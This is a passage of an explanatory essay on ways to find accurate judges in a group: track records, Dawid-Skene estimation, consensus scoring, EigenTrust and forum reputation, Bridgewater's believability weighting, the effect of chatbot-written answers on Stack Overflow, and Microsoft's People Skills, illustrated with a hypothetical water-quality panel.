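Short track records often rank the wrong person first. The next table shows how often Marta, who is right 85% of the time, would have the best record on a panel with four colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, with ties broken at random. It also shows how often the panel would be right if it followed the person with the best record, and if it gave that person three votes. A plain majority vote is right 77% of the time, regardless of their records.

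| Meetings on record | Marta leads | Panel right, obeying the leader | Panel right, leader has three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 74% | 77% |
| 10 | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| 20 | 89% | 82% | 83% |

After five meetings, the panel would do better to ignore the notebook than to follow it. After ten, the notebook is only just past the 68% mark. This is a favourable case, since Marta is far better than the others and results arrive twice a week. In a field where results arrive twice a year, collecting twenty would take a decade.

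Raw records also cause trouble for the log-odds formula. Someone who has been right five times out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and therefore infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich derive a weight that avoids this:

weight = log((a + k) ÷ (b + m − k))

The person has been right k times out of m, and a and b describe what one believed about people's accuracy before seeing any record. If both a and b are set to 1, the formula works as if everyone started with one right and one wrong answer. Someone who has been right five times out of five then gets a weight of 1.79, and someone who has been right fifty times out of fifty gets 3.93.

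They tested several formulas on simulated panels of five experts, with accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The adjusted weight did best however many past answers were available, though it had the advantage of using the distribution the accuracies were drawn from. The unadjusted log-odds weight needed about 60 past answers per expert to outperform a cruder rule that weights each person by their estimated accuracy minus one half. The water panel would take about seven months to collect that many answers.

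Even a long record leaves a person's accuracy quite uncertain. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that someone who gets 80 items out of 100 right has a true accuracy between 74% and 86%, with 95% confidence. The corresponding weights run from 1.05 to 1.82. A gap of three percentage points between two people on a leaderboard after 100 judgments therefore doesn't establish which of them is better.

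### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Many groups never learn whether their members' judgments were correct. The same is true for most of what is rated by Community Notes raters and by the people whose judgments train AI systems. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem in medicine, where several doctors may record a patient's history differently and no true version is available. They showed that one can still estimate each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement and disagreement.

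We could work out who is accurate if we knew the right answers, but to work out the probable answers we need to know how accurate each person is. The algorithm starts with a guess and then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each person's accuracy. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) sets out a simple version in which each person has a single accuracy. A reader can work through it by hand for ten imaginary meetings of the water panel, if "safe" and "unsafe" are treated as equally likely throughout.

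The first step is to treat each meeting's majority view as provisionally correct, and the second is to score everyone against it. Marta was in the majority at nine of the ten meetings, so her provisional accuracy is 90%. Samir's is 80%, Viktor's and Joan's are 70%, and Lena's is 50%.

The third step is to use those accuracies to work out how likely it is that the majority was right at each meeting. At the first meeting, Marta and Samir said "unsafe" and the other three said "safe". The odds in favour of "unsafe" are Marta's 9 to 1 multiplied by Samir's 4 to 1, divided by 2.33 for Viktor, 2.33 for Joan and 1 for Lena. That comes to 6.6 to 1, so there is only a 13% chance that the majority was right.

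| Meeting | Who was in the minority | Chance that the majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta and Samir | 13% |
| 2 | Samir and Lena | 92% |
| 3 and 4 | Viktor and Lena | 97% |
| 5 and 6 | Joan and Lena | 97% |
| 7 | Viktor and Joan | 87% |
| 8 to 10 | Nobody | over 99% |

The fourth step is to score everyone again, this time using the probabilities. For the first meeting, Marta receives 0.87 of a correct answer and Viktor receives 0.13. Her estimated accuracy rises to 95% and Samir's to 87%, while Viktor's and Joan's fall to 62% and Lena's to 42%. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", then repeats the third and fourth steps until the numbers stop changing.

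It is also overconfident in this example. Two more rounds raise Marta's estimated accuracy above 99%, even though the estimate uses only ten meetings and no laboratory results. Passonneau and Carpenter limit such extremes slightly by adding a small fraction of a count to each category before estimating.

The full Dawid-Skene model estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can allow for bias as well as inaccuracy. If Samir calls the water unsafe at the slightest doubt, his "unsafe" is weak evidence, but his "safe" is strong evidence. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with three annotators (people who label data) and two categories, where the second category is four times as common as the first. Two annotators choose the first category and one chooses the second. The dissenter is eight times as likely to give that label when it is correct as when it isn't, while the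 ratios for the other two annotators' labels are only about 1.9 and 2.2. Under the model, the dissenter's answer has an 89% chance of being right. This is partly because the second category is more common, but the chance would still be about 66% if the categories were equally common.

They then applied the model to a real task, identifying which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 online workers for 45 words. For 42 of the words, the model gave at least 80% of its chosen labels a probability above 0.99. The labels cost 33 cents per sentence, compared with 70 cents for a single label from a trained student. But there was no independent answer key to check these probabilities against. They depend on the assumption that, given the true sense, workers' mistakes are independent of each other. A misleading dictionary entry could easily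 violate this assumption by leading many workers to the same wrong answer.

Simulations give a cleaner test because the true answer is known. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, five expert and seven mediocre, with three labels for each item. Majority vote and a vote weighted by each annotator's overall reliability both recovered the true label 85.4% of the time, compared with 88.7% for Dawid-Skene. In another run, where annotators' error rates depended on the true category, both votes recovered 79.4% of labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. The larger gain seems to come from modelling how each person errs, which a single reputation score can't represent.

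Dawid-Skene also assumes that every item belongs to one of a fixed set of categories. That works for classifying water as safe or unsafe, but not for rating the quality of an essay. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a method for combining AI judges' ratings, proves that if quality varies along a continuous scale, Dawid-Skene isn't guaranteed to outperform a plain average even with unlimited data.

Copying is a more serious problem in groups whose members talk to one another. If Joan and Lena always repeat Viktor's answers, the three form the majority at every meeting. The first pass then gives all three a perfect score, and no later pass can correct it, because the algorithm treats their agreement as proof of accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge a related limit, which is that the model can't distinguish correct answers from false ones if too many annotators deliberately give wrong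 answers.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A simpler way to do without the right answers is to rank people by how often they agree with others. This is a form of consensus-based scoring, which means scoring people by how often they agree with the group's combined result. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, explain when it should work. They begin with one benchmark judge, who is right with probability p. Person i, who is right with probability pi, agrees with the benchmark when both are right or both are wrong:

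expected agreement = pi × p + (1 − pi) × (1 − p)

Subtracting person i's expected agreement from person j's gives

(pj − pi) × (2p − 1)

The first bracket is the difference in accuracy we want to find. The second is positive if the benchmark is right more than half the time, zero if it is right exactly half the time, and negative otherwise.

Suppose Marta is right 85% of the time and Viktor 60%. If the benchmark is a person who is right 80% of the time, Marta should agree with that person on 71% of questions and Viktor on 56%, so the ranking is correct. If the benchmark person is right only 40% of the time, Marta should agree on 43% and Viktor on 48%. Viktor now ranks first because he shares more of the benchmark person's mistakes, and collecting more data would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

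Since nobody may know whether a given benchmark is any good, Kurvers and colleagues compare each person with everyone else and average the results. For a group of N people, the expected difference becomes

(pj − pi) × ((N − 2) ÷ (N − 1)) × (2 × average accuracy of the others − 1)

The ranking is then correct if the rest of the group is right more often than not. Using agreement with the majority decision as the measure leads to the same conclusion.

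They tested this on four existing collections of judgments for which the truth was known, and correlated each person's average agreement with their accuracy.

| Judges | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

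In workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, professionals' ratings of one another had a much weaker relationship with accuracy, at best 0.47. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but people's decisions look more informative than their peers' ratings. Kurvers and colleagues found that 20 to 30 decisions were usually enough to identify people who performed well on new cases. Good judges made more similar decisions than poor judges, who were wrong in many different ways.

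The method would work less well for the water panel. Marta should agree with her colleagues 57% of the time on average, and each of them should agree with the rest about 53% of the time. Over thirty meetings, chance could easily hide a gap of under four percentage points. The gap is small because the other members are barely more accurate than a coin toss, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of accuracy. All four of Kurvers and colleagues' groups performed well above chance. Consensus-based scoring therefore works best in groups that are already fairly accurate, and a group that needs a tool to find its one expert may not be that accurate.

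The ranking also doesn't help with questions that most people get wrong. Kurvers and colleagues call these "wicked" cases and found no positive link between agreement and accuracy on them. If only one person spots a rare contamination, that person gets a lower score for it. They can still rank highly overall by being right on ordinary days, but a utility may care most about the rare day. For such cases, Kurvers and colleagues point to a different technique, which looks for answers that are more popular than people predicted.

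Their formula assumes independent judgments. To relax this, they simulated groups of ten in which members tended to be right and wrong on the same cases as a randomly chosen opinion leader. The correlation weakened but remained positive in almost every condition where the average member was better than chance. This kind of dependence is a milder problem than the copying at the water utility, because each simulated member kept their own accuracy. If Joan repeats Viktor's judgments, her accuracy becomes his, and their agreement raises both their scores without being evidence that either is accurate. The safest time to collect judgments for this kind of scoring is before anyone has spoken.

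### Letting imperfect judges score the experts

A group might instead ask several people to assess its experts and combine their assessments. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) models this with separate sets of experts and judges. The experts vote on a yes-or-no question, and the judges, who don't know the answer either, decide how much each expert's vote counts. Each judge estimates an expert's accuracy from how often the two of them expect to agree, which gives the same expression that Kurvers and colleagues use. The judge converts this estimate into a log-odds score, and the expert's weight is the average of all the judges' scores.

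In the paper's main example, five experts have accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The optimal rule follows only the best expert and is right 90% of the time, while equal weights are right 82% of the time. Weights produced by a single judge who is right only 60% of the time give 89.8% accuracy, which is almost all of the possible gain.

A judge this poor can do so well because only the ratios between weights matter. Such a judge underestimates every good expert, since no one agrees with a poor judge very often, but the estimates stay in the right order and shrink in proportion. The resulting weights are close to the crude rule of accuracy minus one half. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when the accuracies are known, this rule is never more than about six percentage points less accurate than the optimal one. In the example, the judge's weights give a different result from the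 optimal ones only when all four others disagree with the best expert, who then loses.

Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that several judges can reproduce the optimal weights exactly even if none of them knows any expert's true accuracy, provided the geometric mean of their estimates of each expert's odds of being right equals the true odds. This requires some judges to overestimate an expert and others to underestimate them, so that the errors cancel. Judges who estimate accuracy from agreement all err towards one half, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

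They then simulated ten judges and five experts with a wide range of accuracies. Forbidding negative scores caused a moderate loss compared with unrestricted scoring, because the group could only ignore an expert who was usually wrong instead of learning from that person by believing the opposite. Requiring each judge's scores to add up to the same total as well added very little to this loss. That is encouraging for practical systems, where unlimited scores would let one overconfident judge decide everything.

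In the model, every judge and expert errs independently. The results worsen sharply once the judges are right less than half the time. The judges then give their highest scores to the experts who share their mistakes, and averaging the scores of more such judges makes the wrong ranking more stable.

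## Reputation scores built from other people's votes

Most online forums add up members' votes on one another's contributions and don't estimate anyone's accuracy. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives members points when others vote for their answers or when the person who asked accepts one as the solution. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes eBay's system, in which buyers and sellers rated each other after every sale and a trader's reputation was the sum of the last six months' ratings.

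These scores measure how much people liked someone's answers, and people may vote before anyone has tested an answer. On a programming forum, well-liked answers are often correct because the person who asked can run the code. Votes can be a much less reliable guide to whether an answer about bacteria in a reservoir is correct.

A simple total also mixes how good someone's answers are with how many they write. A member who posts 500 answers that earn one vote each outscores one who posts 50 answers that earn five each. The total also counts every vote equally, so Lena's vote for an answer on microbiology adds as much as Marta's.

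*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examines ten years of a forum for people who build software on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Members with higher reputation were more likely to get an answer. Among answered questions, the share answered within a day differed by less than three percentage points between reputation levels. The reputation points may not be the cause of these differences, since established members may also ask better questions.

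### Counting a trusted person's vote for more

One improvement is to give more weight to votes from people who are trusted. Each person's score then depends on the scores of the people who voted for them, but the scores can still be calculated mathematically. Kamvar and his co-authors worked out a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where people download files directly from each other's computers and some of them supply fakes.

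In EigenTrust, each user rates every download as good or bad. A user's opinion of a supplier is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones, with negative results set to zero. The system then divides each user's opinions by their total, so everyone has one unit of trust to share out. Rating a friend a thousand times therefore achieves no more than rating only that friend once. Because negative results become zero, however, a supplier who has cheated you looks the same as one you have never dealt with.

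The scores come from this update:

t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

- t is the list of everyone's trust scores, which add up to 1.
- C is a table of the shares, with a row for each person who gives ratings and a column for each person who receives them. C′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by t gives each person the shares that others assigned to them, each multiplied by the giver's own score.
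- p is the starting trust. The operator divides it among a few members known to be trustworthy, such as the network's founders, and gives everyone else zero.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much trust flows back to those starting members in every round.

The computer starts with t equal to p, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new t, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. One can picture a visitor to the utility who keeps asking people whom to see next. The visitor usually follows the last person's recommendation, but with probability a goes back to a starting member. Each person's score is their long-run share of the visits.

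Suppose four members of the water panel each hand out ten endorsements for good judgment about water quality, while Lena abstains.

| From | To Viktor | To Joan | To Samir | To Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor | – | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Joan | 9 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Samir | 3 | 0 | – | 7 |
| Marta | 0 | 2 | 8 | – |

Let a be 0.2, and let Viktor be the only starting member. After one round, Viktor has 0.20, from p, Joan has 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), Samir has 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) and Marta has 0. In the next round, Joan passes most of her trust back to Viktor, and Samir passes some of his to Marta. The scores settle after about thirty rounds. The next table shows these final scores, as well as those when Marta is the only starting member and when all four share the starting trust equally.

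| Member | Total endorsements | Score, starting from Viktor | Score, starting from Marta | Score, starting from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor | 12 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Joan | 10 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Samir | 10 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Marta | 8 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The endorsements are the same in every column, so Marta moves from last place to first only because the operator vouched for her instead of Viktor. If Marta is the starting member, she leads when a is above roughly 0.09. Below that, the endorsements outweigh her head start and Viktor comes first again.

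So a group using EigenTrust still needs to know a few people it can trust, which is much easier than judging every member in a network of thousands but not much easier on a panel of five. The starting members also have less power in a large network than in this example. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, these members had above-average scores but rarely the highest.

The method assumes that people who supply good files also rate others honestly. That is plausible for file sharing, where anyone can open a file and see whether it is a fake. But honesty isn't enough when people rate each other's expertise. The professionals Burgman and colleagues studied were presumably sincere when they rated one another, but their ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. If the most trusted raters share a mistaken idea of who is good, giving their ratings extra weight will make the ranking worse.

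### A test on a Java help forum

In *Expertise Networks in Online Communities* (2007), Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic tested whether this kind of calculation finds people who know their subject. They used a forum where 13,739 people had asked and answered questions about the programming language Java. They had no votes, so they drew a link from each person who asked a question to everyone who replied. A reply is a weaker signal than a vote because it counts even if it is wrong.

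They compared several scores. The simplest was the number of answers a member had posted, and another was the number of different people the member had helped. A third kind, the z-score, also subtracts questions, on the theory that people who ask a lot know less:

z = (answers − questions) ÷ √(answers + questions)

Someone with 90 answers and 10 questions gets 8. Someone with 150 answers and 100 questions gets only 3.2, despite having answered more.

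ExpertiseRank, the most elaborate, adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Each member passes 85% of their score, in equal parts, to the people who answered them, so helping someone who is good at Java raises a member's score more than helping a beginner. It resembles EigenTrust, except that it divides the remaining 15% equally among all members instead of giving it to chosen starting members.

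To check the scores, Zhang and his co-authors picked 135 members at random from those with at least ten posts. Two independent Java experts read the members' messages and placed each person on one of five levels, from newcomer to top expert. The researchers dropped ten members whom the experts placed more than one level apart, and another whose posts gave too little information to judge. For the remaining 124, the two experts' rankings correlated at about 0.8, which is roughly the best agreement one could expect from any algorithm.

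All the scores correlated fairly well with the experts' ratings. To the researchers' surprise, ExpertiseRank did no better than counting answers, and the z-scores did slightly better than all the other scores.

Simulations suggested that simple counts worked well on the Java forum because its strongest members answered questions from anybody, including beginners. Knowing whom someone had helped therefore added little to knowing how many people they had helped. When the researchers simulated a forum that worked this way, the simple counts again compared well with the other methods. In a second simulation, people mostly helped those slightly less skilled than themselves, as busy specialists in a company might. ExpertiseRank and the z-score did best there. HITS, another method borrowed from web search, did worst because it ranked people of middling skill at the top.

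These results favor computed reputation more than the workshop results did, but the test was easier. The sample ranged from beginners to top experts, who are much easier to tell apart than specialists are to rank against each other. The benchmark was also two people's reading of forum posts rather than a count of correct answers. And the members weren't competing to rank highly. If a company announced that it would promote whoever had the best z-score, some people would presumably start replying to everything and stop asking questions.

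### Believability at Bridgewater

Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund that Ray Dalio founded in 1975, made the best-known attempt to run an organisation on such scores. According to Business Insider's *Employees at the world's largest hedge fund rate each other*, every employee had an iPad with an app called Dots for rating colleagues on more than 100 attributes. Ratings ran from 1 to 10, with 7 as average, and included a short explanation and the rater's name. They were public and permanent. Bob Prince, one of the firm's investment chiefs, said he had received about 11,000. The firm averaged these ratings with performance reviews, surveys and tests to produce a public profile of each person, called a baseball card.

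The purpose was what Dalio calls believability-weighted decision making. He argues that giving capable people more say works better than letting one boss decide or counting everyone's vote equally. He considers people most believable when they have repeatedly succeeded at the thing in question and can explain how they reached their conclusions. In meetings, an app showed the plain and weighted averages of the votes. If the two agreed, the matter was settled. Otherwise, people tried again to resolve the disagreement and, if they couldn't, generally went with the weighted result, though the person responsible could sometimes override it. Dalio writes that in forty years he never made a decision against the weighted vote.

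In a TED talk, Dalio described a meeting in which a 24-year-old researcher rated him 3 out of 10 for how he balanced open-mindedness and assertiveness. He also showed a vote in which the weighting reversed the majority's view. A tool like this is attractive because it might let Marta, on the water panel, outvote four colleagues without talking over Viktor.

Giving better judges more weight is sound, but it is much less clear that the scores identified the better judges. Dalio defines believability mainly by track record, but much of what the app collected was colleagues' impressions of each other. An account in Fortune (2024) describes people receiving a red dot if someone disliked their behavior in a meeting. Dalio suggests that others start by having colleagues rank each other and giving slightly more weight to the rankings of those who come out on top, which is the same circular step as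 in EigenTrust. He writes that it isn't difficult to get to "about 65-70pct accurate" but doesn't explain how to measure that.

Dalio's main evidence in the talk is the firm's success, including making money in 23 of the previous 26 years, but that record reflects everything the firm did, not just its weighted voting. A more direct test would be to count how often the plain and weighted results were each right when they differed. Bridgewater could presumably have done this, since the app showed both results, but Dalio doesn't report such a count.

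The journalist Rob Copeland reported in *The Fund* (2023) that the software had been changed to protect the founder, Ray Dalio. According to Business Insider's summary of Copeland's account, *Bridgewater rigged its famous 'believability weighting' system after founder Ray Dalio complained* (2023), Dalio complained to the consultant building the system after learning that two employees, one in investment research and one in IT, had higher believability scores than he did. The consultant then ordered a new rule that made Dalio the baseline for believability in nearly all important categories, so that low ratings from colleagues couldn't lower his score.

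Bridgewater denied this. Its lawyers told the publisher that the system gave no one, including Dalio, special privileges, that it calculated his rating the same way as other people's, and that employees could always review the process. A lawyer for Dalio said there was no believability baseline. In *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates*, Dalio called the book sensational and inaccurate, and wrote that the firm had once rejected Copeland's job application. In *Speaking at a Fortune event, Ray Dalio publicly addresses the bombshell book*, Mathews (2023) noted that Dalio's criticism on stage left out the book's many on-the-record sources, including some very senior colleagues.

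The software's code and old ratings could probably settle this factual dispute, but outsiders can't inspect either. If Copeland is right, the rule went further than EigenTrust's choice of p, because a starting member's score in EigenTrust still falls when others stop endorsing them. Even if he is wrong, the episode illustrates a weakness of any such system, which is that the people with the most to lose from an unflattering score can often have the formula changed.

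The two sides also disagree about whether ratings of different qualities were combined into one number. In Copeland's account, the consultant objected that they were, and compared it to averaging someone's shoe size with their body temperature. Bridgewater replied that there was no single score and that each category had its own believability. Separate scores would be the better design, since a person can judge interest rates very well and job applicants poorly.

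### Attacks, defences and newcomers

Votes take little effort to cast, so people can cast them dishonestly. The simplest way is to upvote each other. If a forum just adds up votes, Viktor and Joan can raise each other's scores without limit. EigenTrust restricts this because each of them has only one unit of trust to give, but they can still gain by giving all of it to each other. In the example with Marta as the starting member, this would raise their combined score from 0.38 to 0.49, although Marta would stay in first place. If *a* were zero, trust that reached the pair would never leave, and they would end up with all of it.

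Kamvar and colleagues simulated this attack on a larger scale. When 40% of the users in a network supplied only fakes and vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were fake if people chose suppliers at random. With EigenTrust, around 10% were fake, mostly because honest users sometimes pass on bad files by mistake. Without the starting members, the conspirators' scores rose sharply. But relying on starting members means that a newcomer, however good, gets no trust until somebody whom those members trust, directly or through others, has dealt with them and rated them well.

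Someone with a bad reputation can also abandon it and return under a new identity. EigenTrust makes this pointless by starting every new account at zero. But an honest newcomer then has the same score as a known cheat, so nobody would choose the newcomer. To let newcomers earn a reputation, the simulated system chose a zero-score supplier 10% of the time. Otherwise it chose suppliers at random in proportion to their scores, because always choosing the top scorer would send almost all requests to a few suppliers.

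An attacker can exploit that 10% by opening thousands of accounts (a "Sybil attack") to fill the pool of unknowns, then discarding each account after it sends a fake file. This also crowds out honest newcomers. If five of them share the pool with 995 fake accounts, each newcomer has a one in a thousand chance of being picked from it, and so receives about one request in 10,000.

The usual defense against fake accounts is to make accounts harder to create. Kamvar and colleagues suggested a puzzle that computers couldn't solve, such as reading text in an image. Software can now read such images, so operators who want the same protection have to ask for something harder to fake, such as a payment, a phone number or an identity document. These requirements burden an attacker who needs thousands of accounts far more than an honest person who needs one. But the honest person must meet them before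 receiving any benefit, and some people have good reasons not to identify themselves. A forum can also refuse to count votes from members who have earned few points, which excludes fake voters but also genuine new members.

Attackers who earn their reputation are harder to stop. In one simulation, conspirators supplied genuine files half the time, and 28% of all downloads were fake even with EigenTrust running. In another, some conspirators supplied only genuine files and used the trust they earned to vouch for accomplices who supplied fakes. Splitting the work this way led to about 5,000 fake downloads for roughly 500 genuine uploads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of genuine uploads when conspirators did both jobs themselves. Kamvar and colleagues also concede that EigenTrust doesn't deal with someone who sends out a virus once in every hundred files. An adviser could similarly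 be reliable on routine questions but mislead people on an important one.

The main limit on these attacks is the work of supplying something genuine. On a forum, that used to mean knowing the subject well enough to write good answers.

### Answers that members didn't write themselves

Language models have made good answers easy to produce, so even on an honest forum a good answer can now be weaker evidence that its author knows the subject. Suppose people who know a subject post a good answer 80% of the time and people who don't know it do so 20% of the time. Each good answer then multiplies the odds that its author knows the subject by 4, and five independent ones multiply them by about 1,000. If chatbots raise the two figures to 90% and 80%, readers get better answers, but each good answer multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and five multiply them by about 1.8.

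Research on Stack Overflow suggests that the effect was only partial in ChatGPT's first year. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) sorted members by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among members with at least ten posts, "consumers" had mostly asked questions and "producers" had mostly answered them. The researchers then compared that year with the year after the release.

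Consumers began to ask fewer questions and post more answers. To see whether AI was involved, the researchers had an OpenAI model answer about 55,000 of the site's questions and measured how similar in meaning members' answers were to the model's. Consumers' answers became more similar to the model's after the release. Askers accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers than before and a larger share of producers' answers, so they could still distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

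Kim and colleagues didn't measure reputation scores, which can rise even when acceptance rates fall. If a member goes from posting ten answers with four accepted to posting thirty with nine accepted, their acceptance rate drops from 40% to 30%, but a score that counts accepted answers more than doubles. The data also end in November 2023. Models have become far better at programming since then, so the answers that askers rejected in 2023 may be a poor guide to what they would reject now.

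Regular members' writing changed as well as that of occasional members. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks words typical of chatbots across Stack Exchange, the family of sites that includes Stack Overflow. The study identified 9,573 regular authors, who had posted at least three answers in the year before ChatGPT's release and at least three in the year after. On sites with more programming content, these authors' use of such words rose by about 60% as much as the site-wide figures. The rise was statistically significant on only one measure, the share of answers containing any such word. Still, it suggests that some people who had earned their reputation before chatbots were adding to it with a chatbot's help. Their old points may be a better measure of what they know than their new ones, but a running total combines the two.

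Stack Overflow responded by banning AI-written answers, but enforcing the ban requires detecting them. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) presents a detection program that outperformed several existing ones, and the site's moderators used its recommendations to find and remove suspect answers. The vocabulary study compared copies of the archive from September 2023 and April 2024 and found that only 4,663 of 3.55 million answers had disappeared in between. On programming-heavy sites, deleted answers posted after ChatGPT's release used chatbot words at nearly twice the rate of those that stayed, so moderators were probably removing some AI-written answers, but with so few deletions they can't have caught many.

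Bans on generative AI may also change who takes part. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) finds that after Stack Exchange sites introduced bans, experienced members contributed a growing share of both questions and answers. The study suggests this is because they care more about human answers. Newcomers may simply have taken their questions to a chatbot, but a forum with fewer newcomers has fewer potential future experts.

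Votes for answers that a chatbot could have written are weak evidence that a member understands the subject. A group needs to know who does understand it, because the chatbot will sometimes be wrong and someone may have to check its work. The member's score still predicts something useful, since a person who always consults a capable chatbot will probably keep giving good answers, but the group could get those answers from the chatbot directly.

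## Finding experts from documents and workplace activity

Programs called expert finders rank people using the written records that most office work leaves, since colleagues rarely vote on one another's judgment. A document shows what its author worked on, but it is much weaker evidence of how good the author's judgment is.

### Scoring people by their documents

Balog, Azzopardi and de Rijke (2006) set out the basic method in *Formal models for expert finding in enterprise corpora*. Someone types a query, and each person's score is:

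score = sum over all documents of (how well the document matches the query) × (how strong the tie is between the document and the person)

Both quantities are probabilities in the original, but any numbers between 0 and 1 will do for an example. Suppose someone at the water utility searches for "bacteria in the reservoir" and the system finds these documents:

| Documents | Match with query | Ties |
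|---|---|---|
| 10 quarterly reports | 0.5 | Joan 0.8, Viktor 0.2 |
| 2 incident reviews | 0.8 | Joan 0.5, Marta 0.3, Viktor 0.2 |
| 1 memo on misread samples | 0.9 | Marta 1 |
| 1 press release | 0.9 | Lena 1 |

Each of Joan's twelve documents adds 0.4 to her score, for a total of 4.8. Marta gets 1.38, Viktor 1.32, Lena 0.9 and Samir nothing. Joan comes first because writing reports is her job. Marta did the analysis for both incident reviews, but Joan wrote them up. Joan's score would be the same even if half her reports were wrong.

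One correction is to divide each person's score by the sum of their ties, which gives an average instead of a total. Joan then drops to 0.53 and Marta rises to 0.86, but Lena, who knows no microbiology, comes first with 0.90 because the only thing she wrote was a press release about bacteria. Averaging therefore replaces a bias towards people who write a lot with a bias towards people who have written about little besides the topic.

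Much depends on how the system estimates the ties between people and documents. Every method of this kind needs such an estimate, as Balog and de Rijke point out in *Associating People and Documents*. Email makes it fairly easy to find the people involved. In *Finding Experts and their Details in E-mail Corpora*, Balog and de Rijke took the list of possible experts from message headers and their contact details from signatures. But a header doesn't show whether the sender worked out an answer or passed on someone else's.

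Balog, Azzopardi and de Rijke compared two ways of searching for experts. The first pools everything a person has written into a single profile and compares the query with that profile. The second, which the formula above describes, finds relevant documents and then looks up the people linked to them. The second method consistently did better on collections from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search methods.

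A likely reason is that pooling discards information about which words occurred together. Suppose Samir has written one document in which 10% of the words are "alarm" and another in which 10% are "toxin". Marta has written one in which each word makes up 6%, and another that contains neither. Only Marta has written about toxin alarms. For the query "toxin alarm", pooling multiplies each person's average frequencies for the two words, which gives Samir 0.25% (5% × 5%) and Marta 0.09% (3% × 3%). Scoring each document separately and then averaging gives Samir zero and Marta 0.18%. Real systems make a small allowance for missing words, but the order would usually be the same.

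### Microsoft's People Skills

People Skills, the Microsoft feature that builds a profile of each employee's skills, uses a wider range of workplace data. According to Microsoft's *Skill sources and AI transparency*, this can include document titles and summaries, email subject lines, transcripts of meetings the employee attended, common phrases in their files, and the job titles of their most frequent contacts. Lena's profile might therefore list microbiology as a skill because she sits in on the panel's meetings and writes to Marta every day.

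Language models from OpenAI match this material to a list of skills. Mighell (2025), in *Announcing People Skills general availability and new Skills agent*, describes a built-in list of more than 16,000 skills, produced with LinkedIn. Each entry includes a description, related skills and the roles that usually involve it, and a company can edit the list or replace it with its own. Mighell also mentions simulated "agent personas" that help pick out the right signals, but gives no formula that an outsider could use to check a result by hand, as one can with Joan's 4.8.

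Microsoft acknowledges that the software ignores activity more than 90 days old and anything done outside Microsoft 365, the company's office software. It also acknowledges that the software may work poorly for soft skills and for field workers, who spend little time in those programs. The software would probably underrate Samir, who spends his days at the reservoir. It could also miss an engineer who handled a contamination crisis last year but has spent the past three months on budgets.

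The software also ranks the skills within each profile. Bajaj (2026), in *People Skills*, reports that Microsoft has improved this ranking so that employees see the most relevant skills first, and that they can now reorder the list themselves. The ranking doesn't compare people. Microsoft says Copilot, its AI assistant, uses the skills people have shared to answer questions about colleagues. If Viktor's and Marta's profiles both list water quality, the profiles alone don't show which of them is the better judge of it.

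Colleagues can see shared skills on a person's profile card in programs such as Outlook and Teams. According to *People Skills*, Microsoft's guide for administrators, managers can see the skills of individuals on their teams, and human-resources analysts can see aggregate figures. Other people can't see the data behind an inferred skill, which protects privacy but also prevents colleagues from checking whether the skill comes from a major project or a few meetings.

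Employees can confirm, reject or add skills. Microsoft displays confirmed skills differently from inferred ones and doesn't suggest a rejected skill again. Confirmation relies only on the employee's own word. Administrators can turn skill inference on by default and let employees opt out, leave it off by default and let them opt in, or disable it for everyone. Employees can separately stop sharing their skills, though this presumably makes them harder to find.

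Until 2026, the software inferred skills only for people with licences for Copilot or Viva, a set of Microsoft tools for managing and training staff. In March, Bajaj announced that administrators could turn on skill inference for people with E3 and E5 licences, standard packages for businesses, if the organisation also had Copilot licences. These employees' profiles refresh every 180 days instead of every 30. If the 90-day limit applies to them too, about half of their work will never count towards their profiles.

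Bajaj writes that early adopters reported "around 80%+ accuracy" when they checked their own inferred skills. This is the share of suggested skills that people accepted, and it ignores any skills the software missed. If the software suggests ten skills to someone who accepts eight and has five others it missed, it is 80% accurate by this measure but has found only 62% of that person's skills. People are also judging themselves, and accepting a skill is weak evidence of how good they are at it.

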